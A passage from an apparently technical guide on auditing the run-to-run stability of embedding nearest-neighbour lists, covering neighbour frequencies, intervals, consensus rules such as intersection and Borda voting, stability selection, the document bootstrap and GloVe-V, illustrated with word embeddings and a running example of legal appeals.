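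The auditor can widen the intervals to allow for the number of pairs. A simple way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by that number. For 1,000 pairs, the lower limit drops from 0.48 to 0.12 for 5/5 and from 0.86 to 0.65 for 25/25. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the interesting pairs from one set of replicates and estimate their frequencies from a fresh set, so that lucky runs in the first set can't inflate the estimates.

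### Why cases near rank k flicker in and out

A neighbour list of length k includes the case ranked k and excludes the next one, even if their similarities differ only in the third decimal place. Rettenmeier gives an example from two word2vec runs on English Wikipedia, with "momentum" as the query word. In the first run, "angular" ranked ninth with a cosine of 0.576, and "velocity" ranked fifteenth with 0.564. In the second run, "angular" fell to eleventh with 0.570, and "velocity" rose to eighth with 0.582. On a list of ten, "velocity" replaced "angular" after their cosines changed by 0.018 and 0.006 respectively.

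How much a word flickers depends on the gap between it and its competitors compared with how much their similarities vary from run to run. Rettenmeier estimated the mean and standard deviation of these cosines from 32 runs:

| Rank by mean | Word | Mean cosine with "momentum" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inertia | 0.650 | 0.010 |
| 2 | momenta | 0.633 | 0.011 |
| 3 | kinetic | 0.621 | 0.009 |
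| 5 | vorticity | 0.584 | 0.011 |
| 10 | massless | 0.567 | 0.011 |
| 50 | spherically | 0.527 | 0.011 |

The first two words are 0.017 apart, more than one standard deviation. The mean falls by about 0.003 per place between ranks 5 and 10, and by about 0.001 per place between ranks 10 and 50. The standard deviation stays near 0.01 throughout. In a list of ten, several words on either side of the cutoff are therefore within one standard deviation of it, so small changes in training can reorder them.

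The choice of k can change which queries look stable. Rettenmeier ranked 1,000 words by how much their neighbour lists overlapped between runs, using lists of several lengths. For word2vec, the ranking based on two neighbours correlated at 0.65 with the ranking based on 50. For fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words, the correlation was 0.29. An auditor who changes k after seeing the results could therefore make a query's neighbours look more or less dependable.

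### Turning a margin into a frequency

Neighbour frequency records only whether a case made the list in each run. A case that makes the list by a wide margin in all five runs and one that barely makes it each time both get 5/5, although the second is much more likely to drop out in the next run. The similarity scores can distinguish the two cases if the auditor knows how the scores are distributed.

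Rettenmeier examined the distribution of cosines across 128 retrainings for each of three methods (word2vec, GloVe and fastText) on Wikipedia text in seven languages, reshuffling the documents each time. In the first three English word2vec runs, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805, 0.6840 and 0.6782. Based on a standard test of 10,000 random word pairs for each combination of method and language, the cosines were roughly normal in most cases, with word2vec an exception, especially in Hindi and Finnish.

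If two similarities x and y are normal and independent, with means μx and μy and standard deviations σx and σy, the probability that x is larger is:

P(x > y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, with Φ(0) = 0.50, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. For "inertia" and "momenta", the gap is 0.017 and the combined standard deviation is 0.0149. Their ratio is 1.14, so "inertia" should rank above "momenta" in about 87% of runs. Rettenmeier's full calculation, which includes the other candidates, gives "inertia" a probability of 0.867 of being the nearest neighbour.

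For a longer list, the full calculation becomes cumbersome, but an auditor can adapt the idea. In each replicate, the auditor finds the kth highest similarity among all the other candidates and subtracts it from the similarity of the case in question. The case is on the list exactly when this margin is positive. If the margins are roughly normal:

frequency ≈ Φ(mean margin / standard deviation of the margin)

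Suppose R's margins in the five replicates are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.02. Their mean is 0.006 and their standard deviation is 0.021, which gives a frequency of about 0.61, close to the 3/5 from counting. If T's margins have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, its estimated frequency is 0.98. However, the mean and standard deviation are uncertain with only five replicates, so the lower 95% limit for T rises only from 0.48 to about 0.65, and even that assumes the margins are normal.

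These figures are approximate. Rettenmeier's formula treats a query's similarities to different words as independent, but he tested independence only on word pairs with no word in common. Two similarities that share a query word might well rise and fall together, because both depend on the same vector. Computing margins within each replicate avoids the independence assumption but still assumes normality.

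Rettenmeier also compared the overlap that the formula predicted for the single nearest neighbour with the observed overlap. The correlation was above 0.95 for every method and language. High correlation doesn't guarantee accurate values, and in the example he plots, the predictions were mostly somewhat too high.

The approximation is least reliable for very small probabilities. Rettenmeier puts the chance that the word ranked 100th would rank above "inertia" in a given run at no more than about 3 in 10³³. No feasible number of retrainings could check this figure, and in practice it means only that the auditor can ignore that word.

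### A similarity threshold instead of a fixed k

Part of the variation in neighbour lists between runs comes from their fixed length, since a case can drop out when another case's similarity rises, even if its own stays the same. Rekabsaz, Lupu and Hanbury (2016), in *Uncertainty in Neural Network Word Embedding Exploration of Threshold for Similarity*, argued for keeping every word above a similarity threshold instead. They trained five identically configured word2vec models on Wikipedia and assumed, without testing, that each similarity was normally distributed across the five. They then summed the probabilities that each word exceeds a given similarity to get the expected number of neighbours above that threshold.

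They set the threshold where the expected number equals 1.6, the average number of synonyms per word in the WordNet dictionary. This gave a threshold of 0.818 for vectors of 100 numbers and 0.708 for vectors of 300. In document searches, it did as well as the best threshold they tried or was statistically indistinguishable from it. This is evidence about search quality, but it doesn't show whether the selected words are the same from run to run.

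With a threshold, each case's frequency doesn't depend on how similar the other cases are, but cases near the threshold will still count as neighbours in some runs and not in others. A threshold is also hard to reuse across models. The closest word to "momentum" in Rettenmeier's 300-number vectors has a mean cosine of 0.650, so a threshold of 0.708 would usually leave "momentum" with no neighbours.

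Rekabsaz and colleagues also observed that two runs differed less on high similarities than on low ones, which would help an auditor who looks only at close neighbours. Rettenmeier's figures for "momentum" don't show this pattern. The word ranked 1,000th has a mean cosine of 0.383 and a standard deviation of 0.009, which is slightly smaller than the standard deviation for "inertia". An auditor should therefore measure the spread for the model being audited.

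### Reporting an interval on the similarity

An auditor could also report how precisely the replicates estimate the similarity between two cases, instead of listing neighbours. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) proposed a simple rule in *The Geometry of Culture*, a study of how words relate to gender, race and class. For a 90% interval, the researcher trains one model on each of 20 bootstrap corpora, sorts the 20 similarities, and takes the second smallest and second largest as the limits. For a 95% interval, the researcher does the same with 40 corpora. The rule assumes that the texts are independent draws from one population.

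The resulting intervals are narrower than labelled. The range between the ith and jth of n sorted values contains, on average, a share (j − i)/(n + 1) of the distribution that produced them. This share is 17/21, or 81%, for the first rule and 37/41, or 90%, for the second. Using the smallest and largest values instead raises it to 19/21, or 90%, with 20 corpora and 39/41, or 95%, with 40. The share also varies between sets of replicates. For the published 20-corpus rule, it typically falls between 62% and 94%.

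An interval on the similarity has the advantage of not depending on k or on the other candidates, but it can't show whether a case is on the list. If R's similarity lies between 0.60 and 0.74, R might be the nearest case or the fiftieth, depending on how similar the other candidates are. The similarities might also all rise or fall together from one replicate to the next, which would make every interval wide even though the list stayed the same.

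Rettenmeier recalculated the expected overlap after giving every word pair the same standard deviation, so that only the spacing between mean similarities could make one word's neighbours more stable than another's. These recalculated overlaps still had a correlation of at least 0.968 with the observed ones. Neighbours were unstable mainly because competitors' mean similarities were close together, and much less because some similarities varied more than others.

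Rettenmeier concludes that neighbour overlap is a poor measure of instability and recommends comparing a word's similarities to the whole vocabulary instead. That is a good argument for researchers who want to compare training methods. Which words appear as neighbours still matters to an auditor, but a low frequency does not show that the model's estimate of the similarity is imprecise. Reporting the frequency with an interval on the similarity lets a reader see whether a neighbour is unstable because its own similarity varies a lot between runs or because other words have nearly the same similarity.

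### What a report should show

For case R, a complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Neighbour frequency | 3/5 (0.60) |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| Replicates (m) | 5 |
| List length (k) | 3, from a pool of 1,000 |
| What varied | Seed only; same 1,000 appeals and same hardware |

The raw count should appear next to the decimal, because 0.60 could come from 3 lists out of 5 or 60 out of 100. If the auditor selected R from a large search, the entry should also give the number of pairs searched. Rules for how high a frequency must be to keep a neighbour can come afterwards, and readers who have the counts can apply their own.

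The last field can change the frequency a lot. When Rettenmeier replaced reshuffled copies of English Wikipedia with bootstrap corpora, the typical difference in a word pair's cosine between two word2vec runs grew by 87%. If the standard deviations for "inertia" and "momenta" grew by as much and their means stayed the same, "inertia" would rank above "momenta" in 73% of runs instead of 87%.

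## Rules for combining many neighbour lists into one

Counts like 5/5 and 3/5 describe each candidate, but the auditor still has to decide which cases to report as the query's neighbours. Consensus neighbours are the neighbours kept after the lists of many replicates are combined by a stated rule. The main choices are:

- Strict intersection keeps only the cases that every replicate lists.
- A frequency threshold keeps every case whose neighbour frequency reaches a chosen value, such as more than half.
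- Ranking by average similarity sets the lists aside. The auditor averages each candidate's cosine with the query over all replicates and keeps the k highest.
- Rank voting gives each case points for its place on each list and keeps the k cases with the most points. In a Borda count on lists of three, the nearest case gets three points, the second two, the third one, and an unlisted case none.

For the new appeal, the five replicates give these results:

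| Rule | Consensus neighbours |
|---|---|
| Strict intersection | P, T |
| Frequency above 1/2 | P, T, R |
| Average similarity | Needs the cosines, which the lists don't contain |
| Borda count | P (14 points), T (9), R (5) |

U and V get one Borda point each. S appears in no replicate's list, so none of the rules that work from the lists can select it. Combining the lists does not settle whether the result should replace the deployed model's own list.

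The rules agree closely here but can give different results. A case that comes first in two replicates and is missing from the other three gets six Borda points, while a case that comes third in all five gets only five. Averaging can select a case that no replicate lists. Suppose appeal W comes fourth in every replicate with a similarity of 0.70, while R has 0.75 in the three replicates that list it and 0.55 in the other two. W's average of 0.70 is higher than R's 0.67, so W takes third place behind P and T.

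Ranking by average similarity and Borda voting normally return k cases, but intersection may return none. A frequency threshold of π returns at most k/π cases, because the frequencies add up to k. With k = 3 and π = 0.6, it returns between zero and five cases.

### Strict intersection depends on the number of runs

Under strict intersection, which seems the most cautious rule, training more replicates can remove neighbours from the combined list but never add them. The same is true of Consistency@K. The table gives the probability that a case is kept under strict intersection and under a threshold of 0.8.

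| Replicates | True frequency 0.9, strict intersection | True frequency 0.9, threshold 0.8 | True frequency 0.5, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.002 |

With a threshold, adding replicates reduces the chance of dropping a dependable neighbour or keeping an undependable one. However many replicates the developer trains, a case whose true frequency is exactly at the threshold of 0.8 has a roughly even chance of being kept, so readers still need the counts for cases near the threshold.

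### Averaging similarities without aligning the spaces

An auditor can average cosines from different replicates directly, but averaging the embeddings can produce meaningless results. Suppose one replicate represents two appeals as (3, 4) and (3, −4), with a cosine of −0.28. A second replicate learns the mirror image, with (3, −4) for the first appeal and (3, 4) for the second. The cosine is still −0.28, so the average cosine is too. But averaging the vectors gives (3, 0) for both appeals, which makes two very different appeals identical.

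An and Tang (2025), in *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning*, faced the same problem when they combined different two-dimensional maps of one dataset, which can also be rotated or reflected relative to one another. They first converted each map into a table of pairwise distances, which rotation and reflection don't change. Unlike cosines, distances depend on a map's overall scale, so their method also fits a scaling for each map.

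Cosines can still differ in spread between replicates. If similarities range from 0.2 to 0.9 in one replicate and from 0.6 to 0.8 in another, the first will have more influence on the order of the averages. Replicates of a single recipe are unlikely to differ that much, but an auditor who finds that they do can average ranks instead.

### TextEssence: filtering the queries before reading their neighbours

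Sivaraman, Perer and colleagues (2021) built averaging into *TextEssence*, a tool for comparing bodies of text. They tested it on scientific articles about COVID-19, split by the month they entered a public collection, from March to October 2020. For each month, they trained ten replicate models on that month's articles. The models embed medical concepts from SNOMED CT, a standard list of clinical terms, instead of single words.

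Their tool first decides which concepts have neighbours stable enough to interpret. For a concept c and m replicates, it computes an "embedding confidence":

EC@k(c) = (1 / (m(m − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |kNNᵢ(c) ∩ kNNⱼ(c)|

Here kNNᵢ(c) is the set of c's k nearest neighbours in replicate i. The formula counts the neighbours that each pair of replicates shares and averages over all pairs. Sivaraman and colleagues set k to 5 and called a concept "high-confidence" if its score exceeded 0.5.

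Sivaraman and colleagues describe the score as a mean overlap, but their formula doesn't divide by k, so the score ranges from 0 to k instead of from 0 to 1. For the five appeals lists, the formula gives 2.3, whereas the mean overlap is 0.77. With the formula as written and k = 5, a threshold of 0.5 admits any concept whose replicates share more than half a neighbour on average, an overlap of only 0.10. If the code divides by k, the replicates must share more than 2.5 of five neighbours on average.

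The second reading is more likely. They recommend 0.5 as a starting point without tying it to any value of k, which makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. It also fits the small number of concepts that passed:

| Month (2020) | Words (millions) | Concepts | High-confidence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 158 | 38,451 | 15,100 | 39% |
| April | 41 | 25,142 | 1,851 | 7% |
| May | 125 | 40,297 | 5,051 | 13% |
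| June | 34 | 19,749 | 2,729 | 14% |
| July | 35 | 19,334 | 2,800 | 14% |
| August | 31 | 19,134 | 2,407 | 13% |
| September | 38 | 20,947 | 4,381 | 21% |
| October | 44 | 21,470 | 1,990 | 9% |

If they applied the formula as printed, 93% of April's concepts had replicates that shared half a neighbour or less, which is possible for rare concepts but would be extreme. Either way, most concepts failed in every month. The amount of text doesn't fully explain which months had higher pass rates, since May had more than three times as many words as September but a lower rate.

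For each concept that passes the filter, the tool lists "aggregate neighbours", the high-confidence concepts with the highest average cosine similarity to it over the ten replicates. The filter therefore applies to both the query and the candidates, so a concept that belongs on a query's list in every replicate is still left out if its own neighbours are unstable.

The eligibility filter matters when the tool compares months. From March to September, the neighbours of anosmia (loss of smell) included taste and throat pain. In October they included vomiting, nausea and cough. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the change to researchers starting to treat anosmia as a common symptom of COVID-19, which is plausible. But the number of eligible neighbours also fell by more than half between September and October. If "taste" failed October's filter, it would have dropped off the list even if it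 was still as similar to anosmia as before. An auditor can check this by rebuilding both months' lists using only the concepts that passed the filter in both.

### What voting over five runs achieves

A consensus of five replicates might change if another five were used. Méroué and colleagues tested this on their knowledge-graph models. For each type of model, they took 25 trained versions from their earlier experiments and divided them at random into five groups of five. They combined the predictions within each group using Borda voting and range voting, which adds up the scores that the models give each candidate. They then measured how many of the top ten predictions the groups had in common.

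Voting made the predictions more stable for every type of model, but the groups still disagreed. Without voting, two RotatE models shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten predictions on the Freebase data and 2.3 on the WordNet data. Some of the 25 versions differed in only one of the four seeds, so they were not fully independent retrainings. This probably made little difference, since changing one seed had altered the models about as much as changing all four.

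Five runs are not enough, apparently because lower-ranked neighbours have nearly equal similarities. Averaging m independent replicates divides the standard deviation of a similarity by √m. In Rettenmeier's figures for "momentum", a single run ranks "inertia" above "momenta" 87% of the time, and an average of five runs would do so about 99% of the time. But near tenth place, the words are only about 0.003 apart, and a word with that lead ranks higher in 58% of single runs and 67% of five-run averages. Below tenth place, the gaps shrink to about 0.001, and the auditor would need roughly 100 replicates to reduce the standard deviation to the size of one gap.

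Another way to handle near-ties is to let the list grow. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) defines an "inflated top-k", which always includes the k highest-scoring items and can add others that score almost as high. If the scores come from a stable learning algorithm, the list has a stability guarantee, and no other method with this guarantee returns exactly k items more often. An auditor may find a list of twelve with a note about near-ties more useful than a list of ten whose last places are arbitrary.

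An auditor can count votes on neighbour lists just as on lists of predictions, because both rank candidates from a fixed pool. Méroué and colleagues also write that voting does not apply to neighbourhoods in the embedding space and so leaves instability there unaddressed. This claim is too strong, but it is correct in a narrower sense, because a vote produces only a list and not an embedding that someone could use to cluster cases or find rules.

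Averaging cosines produces a single space. If the auditor scales every embedding to length one and joins a case's vectors from all m replicates end to end, the cosine between two joined vectors equals the average of the m separate cosines. But each joined vector has m times as many dimensions, and embedding a new case requires running every replicate. An and Tang's method instead fits one low-dimensional map to all the distance tables, which introduces some distortion.

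### Choosing a threshold by stability selection

A threshold of one half is a convention. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) shows how to derive a threshold from the number of errors one is willing to accept. The paper is about variable selection, which means finding which of many measurements are related to an outcome. One example uses 115 samples of a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes measured in each, to find which genes affect its production of vitamin B2. The Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, can select different genes when the samples change.

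One remedy is to run the Lasso on about 100 random halves of the samples and keep the genes selected in at least a fraction π of the runs. The share of runs that select a gene resembles a neighbour frequency.

To test the method, Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could carry no information about vitamin production. The Lasso with its usual tuning selected 14 shuffled genes. The four genes that the Lasso selected most often were all unshuffled. When they also randomised the Lasso's penalties, it selected all six unshuffled genes more often than any shuffled gene.

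Let p be the number of variables, q the average number selected in each run, and V the number of irrelevant variables that pass the threshold. For π above 1/2 and under assumptions discussed below, the expected value of V satisfies:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

For a neighbour list, q becomes k and p becomes N. With k = 3, N = 1,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the bound is 9/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.045 false neighbours per query, or 45 over 1,000 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the bound to about 0.011 per query. With k = 10, the bound is 0.5 per query at a threshold of 0.6 and 0.125 at 0.9.

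An auditor who will accept v false neighbours per query can solve for the threshold:

π = ½ (1 + k² / (N v))

For k = 10, N = 1,000 and v = 0.2, this gives 0.75.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proved a similar result for a version that repeatedly splits the data in half and runs the selection on both halves. Suppose a developer makes five splits, trains one replicate on each half, and finds that nine of the ten replicates list a certain case. Both halves then list the case in four of the five splits. In general, if a share π of the replicates list a case, both halves list it in at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits.

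This is unlikely for an incidental neighbour. If a replicate trained on half the data lists the case with probability f, the replicates trained on the two halves both list it with probability f², because the halves share no documents. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean f² reaches 2π − 1 with probability at most f²/(2π − 1). For f = 0.05 and π = 0.6, this is 0.0025/0.2, or about 1%. Setting f to k/N and summing over N cases gives the bound above.

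### Where neighbour lists break the assumptions

Setting f to k/N for every irrelevant case is the weak point. Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the selection method is no worse than random guessing and that irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which roughly means that all are equally likely to be selected. They concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than they would like, but they found that the bound held up well on real data.

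Irrelevant appeals are not exchangeable. If a law firm used the same template for the new appeal and 40 old ones, those 40 may appear on the lists far more often than other appeals that are equally irrelevant to the merits. A template appeal with a true frequency of 0.8 will usually pass a threshold of 0.6, even though the bound is only 0.045 false neighbours.

Shah and Samworth drop both assumptions and instead bound the number of variables that pass the threshold despite a low probability of selection in a single run. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) describes these as variables that "are unlikely to be selected but are selected". With 1,000 variables, 50 selected per run and a threshold of 0.6, the method keeps on average at most a quarter as many variables with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data does. The bound suits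 an audit because usually nobody has defined a true neighbour. It protects against chance selections but not against template appeals, which recur across runs for a bad reason.

The bound also depends on how the replicates differ. Two bootstrap corpora share about 40% of the original documents, so the argument from separate halves doesn't apply. Shah and Samworth found that bootstrap sampling gives very similar estimates, but most of their theory doesn't cover it. If the models are trained on halves instead, the frequencies describe models trained on 500 appeals rather than 1,000. And if the same appeals serve as training documents and as candidates, each candidate belongs to exactly one half of every split, which creates a dependence between the halves that the theorem doesn't allow for.

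The bound is unnecessary for replicates that differ only in their seeds, because they are independent once the corpus is fixed. If the lists were random, about 0.0003 cases per query would appear in three or more of the five, compared with the bound's 0.045.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give very similar results. Neighbour lists can be much more sensitive to the threshold. In Antoniak and Mimno's seven lists for "pregnancy", the most frequent words appear in four lists, a frequency of 0.57, so a majority rule keeps four words but a threshold of 0.6 keeps none. Shah and Samworth found that stability selection lost power when variables were strongly correlated, because the selection probabilities then spread out between 0 and 1. Crowding around rank k has a similar effect on neighbour frequencies.

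A threshold of 1 turns the method into strict intersection. Bach proposed this in 2008 as Bolasso, which keeps the variables that the Lasso selects in every bootstrap sample (*Loss-guided Stability Selection*, 2022). Meinshausen and Bühlmann note Bach's proof that Bolasso finds the right variables as the data grow, if the number of variables stays fixed and the Lasso's penalty shrinks at a particular rate. Intersection can work there because the Lasso comes to select the relevant variables in almost every sample. A neighbour's frequency need not approach 1 as the corpus grows, because changing the seed can still alter the lists.

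### Checking a consensus on held-out replicates

An auditor can test any of these rules by setting some replicates aside, forming the consensus from the rest, and counting how many consensus neighbours appear on the held-out lists. For the appeals, one can hold out each replicate in turn and apply the majority rule to the other four:

| Held-out replicate | Consensus of the other four | Found on the held-out list |
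|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, T | P, T |
| 2 | P, T | P, T |
| 3 | P, T, R | P, T |
| 4 | P, T | P, T |
| 5 | P, T, R | P, T |

The held-out lists contain ten of the twelve consensus neighbours, or 83%. A fair baseline is a single list, which shares 77% of its cases with another replicate on average. The consensus does only slightly better here, and it contains fewer cases.

Three of the five replicates list R, but it fails the held-out check both times it enters the consensus, a side effect of rotating through so few replicates. When the held-out list contains R, only two of the other four do, which is not a majority, so R enters the consensus only when the held-out list lacks it. An auditor with more replicates can avoid this by choosing a fixed held-out group before looking at any lists.

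He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, ran a similar check on a method for explaining a language model's predictions. The method learns a dictionary of features from the vectors that the model uses to score each token. To explain why the model scores "bug" higher than "insect", for example, it finds the features that favor each word and collects the tokens most strongly associated with them. The researchers trained three dictionaries with different seeds at each of two dictionary sizes. They took the tokens that two dictionaries both produced and counted how many the third also produced.

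The third dictionary found 72% to 75% of the tokens that the first two agreed on. A simpler method based on nearest neighbours found 43% to 49%, and token groups for unrelated comparisons found 1% to 2%. The full groups had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.21 to 0.24 between runs, so keeping only the tokens that two runs agreed on gave a much more reproducible set. The two baselines are worth copying, because without them a reader can't tell whether any sensible method would have found the same tokens.

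A held-out replicate tests the consensus only for the procedure that produced it. For example, the dictionary that He and colleagues released publicly came from an earlier version of their preprocessing and contained only 36% of the tokens shared by at least two of the three newer dictionaries.

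## What a neighbour frequency is uncertainty about

Held-out replicates show whether a consensus recurs, but the meaning of that recurrence depends on how the developer made the replicates. Suppose case T appears on the lists of 96 of 100 replicates trained on the same 1,000 appeals with new seeds, but of only 61 of 100 trained on bootstrap corpora. Both frequencies can be right because they estimate different things. The first estimates how often the list would include T if the developer retrained on these appeals. The second is meant to estimate how often it would include T if the agency had received other appeals from the same source.

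### The same appeals again, or other appeals

Let L(D, s) be the neighbour list that results from training on corpus D with seed s. The two frequencies aim at different probabilities:

seed frequency = P(T ∈ L(D, s)), where D is the actual corpus and s is random

population frequency = P(T ∈ L(D′, s)), where D′ is a new corpus from the same source and s is random

The developer can bring the count as close to the seed frequency as needed by drawing more seeds, within the limits of the budget. The population frequency is harder to estimate because nobody has the other corpora. The bootstrap draws substitutes for them from D, so its count approaches the population frequency only if D represents the source well enough.

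The binomial intervals described earlier cover the error from training a limited number of replicates. With 10,000 bootstrap replicates that error would almost disappear, but any error from using D as a stand-in would remain. Similarly, when Rettenmeier repeated a stability experiment with a fresh set of 16 runs, the words' stability scores in the two sets had correlations above 0.92. This is good evidence that 16 runs were enough to rank words by stability, but it doesn't show what would happen with other documents.

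T's drop from 0.96 to 0.61 suggests that its place depends on a fairly small number of files, which the auditor could look for.

### Three premises about the documents

A bootstrap count can be read as a population frequency only if the documents are a sample from a larger population, they are independent, and the document is the right unit to resample. Real collections often violate at least one of these assumptions.

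If the 1,000 appeals are all the agency has decided, and the auditor only wants to describe that archive, there is no sampling error because no appeals are missing. The bootstrap still produces variation, because it resamples the same way whether the data are a complete archive or a small sample. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance of an average by 1 − n/M, where n is the sample size and M is the population size. The true variance is a fifth of what the bootstrap gives for 1,000 appeals drawn at random from 1,250, and zero for 1,000 out of 1,000.

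One can reply that the archive is a product of chance, since other people might have appealed and other officials might have written the decisions. This view makes sense if the auditor wants to know about next year's appeals. But the law may change before then, and a bootstrap corpus would contain no appeals decided under the new law.

The bootstrap variance is usually too small when documents are correlated. Suppose 50 offices each decided 20 of the appeals, and some numerical feature of the texts has a correlation of 0.1 between appeals from the same office. The variance of the feature's average is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be for independent appeals, so resampling single appeals understates the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.7. Resampling whole offices would help, as with the law firm's filings, but not with a leading decision that officials in every office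 cite afterwards, because that links appeals across offices.

An ordinary bootstrap varies features of a curated training set that the developer's selection procedure would hold fixed. If the developer chose 500 successful and 500 unsuccessful appeals, a bootstrap corpus will usually contain between about 470 and 530 successful ones. Drawing 500 from each group separately preserves the even split. But if the developer deliberately included a landmark appeal, the bootstrap will still omit it from about 37% of the corpora.

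### GloVe-V: uncertainty with the corpus held fixed

In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues object to the third premise. GloVe's training objective contains word counts but no documents, so they argue that a bootstrap over documents measures uncertainty about something other than what the embeddings estimate. Their alternative, GloVe-V, computes a variance for each word's embedding from a single trained model.

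GloVe gives each word i an embedding wᵢ, a context vector vᵢ, and two constants, bᵢ and cᵢ. Training adjusts them so that, for each pair of words i and j,

wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ counts how often word j occurs near word i, usually with more weight for closer occurrences. The training program minimises the squared errors, each multiplied by a weight f(Xᵢⱼ). The weight is (Xᵢⱼ/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 above that, so pairs that never occur together have no influence.

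The variance then follows in five steps:

1. Train GloVe once on the whole corpus, and freeze all the context vectors and constants.
2. Treat the embedding of word i as the unknown in a regression. Each word j that occurs near i supplies one data point, with log Xᵢⱼ − bᵢ − cⱼ as the outcome and the entries of vⱼ as the predictors. If training has reached its optimum, the weighted least-squares solution is the GloVe embedding itself.
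3. Assume that the regression errors are independent and normal, with variance σᵢ²/f(Xᵢⱼ). Pairs with low counts are therefore noisier.
4. Estimate σᵢ² by adding up the weighted squared errors and dividing by K − D, where K is the number of distinct words that occur near i and D is the length of the embedding.
5. Apply the standard regression formula for the covariance of the estimated coefficients:

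Σᵢ = σᵢ² (Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Σᵢ on the left is the D × D covariance matrix of word i's embedding. The sum on the right runs over the words that occur near i. If embeddings had only one entry, the variance would be σᵢ² divided by the sum of f(Xᵢⱼ)vⱼ². Four times as many context words with similar weights and vectors would then quarter the variance and halve the standard error.

A researcher can estimate the variance of a cosine with the delta method, which approximates the cosine as a linear function near the estimated embeddings. Alternatively, they can draw new embeddings from the fitted normal distributions many times and recompute the cosine for each draw. An auditor could also rebuild the neighbour list for each draw and count how often each word appears. The result would look like a neighbour frequency, but it would not show how the neighbours vary across new seeds or new documents.

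According to Vallebueno and colleagues, GloVe-V holds the choice of documents, the hyperparameters, the context vectors and the constants fixed. It also largely leaves out differences between seeds, because it takes the context vectors from one training run and treats them as optimal, although another seed would usually produce different ones.

The independence assumption in step 3 is also open to doubt, for much the same reason as the independence of documents. If one court opinion uses "pregnancy" forty times, the words that occur near it all come from one judge's account of one case, so the errors in their counts are probably correlated. GloVe-V would treat the counts as separate evidence. Vallebueno and colleagues defend independence as a reasonable assumption that keeps the calculation manageable for a large vocabulary.

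The method works only for GloVe and only for words with more distinct context words than the embedding has dimensions. In a New York Times corpus, it covers 96% of words when embeddings have 50 dimensions but only 36% when they have 300. An auditor of a hospital or appeals model can't use the formula directly. Vallebueno and colleagues note that embeddings from large language models are also single estimates and raise similar questions.

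### Where the document bootstrap and GloVe-V disagree

Vallebueno and colleagues compared the two methods on texts from 1900 to 1999 in the Corpus of Historical American English. They trained one GloVe model on the full corpus for GloVe-V and 100 models on bootstrap corpora. They then compared the methods' standard errors, averaged by word frequency, for the cosine similarities of 1,600 random word pairs.

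The GloVe-V standard errors depended more on word frequency than the bootstrap's did. The bootstrap's could be smaller or larger, depending on how the words were spread over documents. Suppose a rare word occurs once in each of 100 documents, always in much the same way. It will occur about 100 times in a bootstrap corpus, give or take ten, so its counts hardly change and its similarities look precise. GloVe-V can still give it a large variance, because the model has few data points for estimating its vector.

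A bursty word can show the opposite pattern. If it occurs 1,000 times in each of four documents and nowhere else, its count varies widely between bootstrap corpora, and so do its similarities. GloVe-V may still estimate little uncertainty in its embedding, because the full corpus contains 4,000 occurrences.

The research question determines whether the bootstrap gives too little uncertainty in the first case and too much in the second. The comparison has no known true value to check either method against. For a scholar who wants to know whether four documents are responsible for a result, the large bootstrap variance is correct. Vallebueno and colleagues accept this and recommend the document bootstrap for testing how sensitive a result is to particular documents, and GloVe-V for hypothesis tests that hold the corpus fixed.

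The corpus in this comparison is also curated, since its compilers balanced fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers. An ordinary document bootstrap lets that balance vary between resamples, which may add some variation that the compilers had ruled out.

GloVe-V does let researchers keep words that a filter on unstable words would remove, because it estimates a variance for each word. Vallebueno and colleagues used it to measure whether Asian surnames lie closer than white surnames to words that describe people as outsiders. Researchers usually drop rare surnames from such studies because their positions are uncertain. In this study, using only the most frequent Asian surnames exaggerated the bias, probably because many of them belong to historical figures such as Mao. The researchers could instead keep the rare surnames and let the interval reflect their uncertainty. The confidence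 filter in TextEssence could introduce a similar bias by removing uncertain words.

### What "doctor" shows about ranks

Vallebueno and colleagues also ranked a set of health-care occupations by cosine similarity to "doctor", with 95% intervals. They could not statistically distinguish the ranks of the top three words from one another, or those of the fourth to tenth words from one another. The p-value for the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist", for example, was 0.10.

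They tested the difference directly, which is better than checking whether two intervals overlap. Both cosines depend on the embedding of "doctor", so they share some error, which cancels in the difference. The order of two words can therefore be quite certain even when their intervals overlap.

The ties within the top three would not affect an auditor who reports the three nearest occupations without ordering them. Which occupations make that list depends on the gap between third and fourth place. The grouping suggests that this gap is larger, though the paper does not test this.

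If the p-value of 0.10 is two-sided, the difference between "surgeon" and "dentist" is about 1.64 standard errors. About 95% of random draws from the fitted normal distributions would then keep the two words in their observed order. An auditor would report a frequency of 0.95 and might call the order dependable, but someone using the usual 5% significance level would say the data can't establish it. High frequencies can look more convincing than they are because each draw starts from the observed similarities, which already contain an error.

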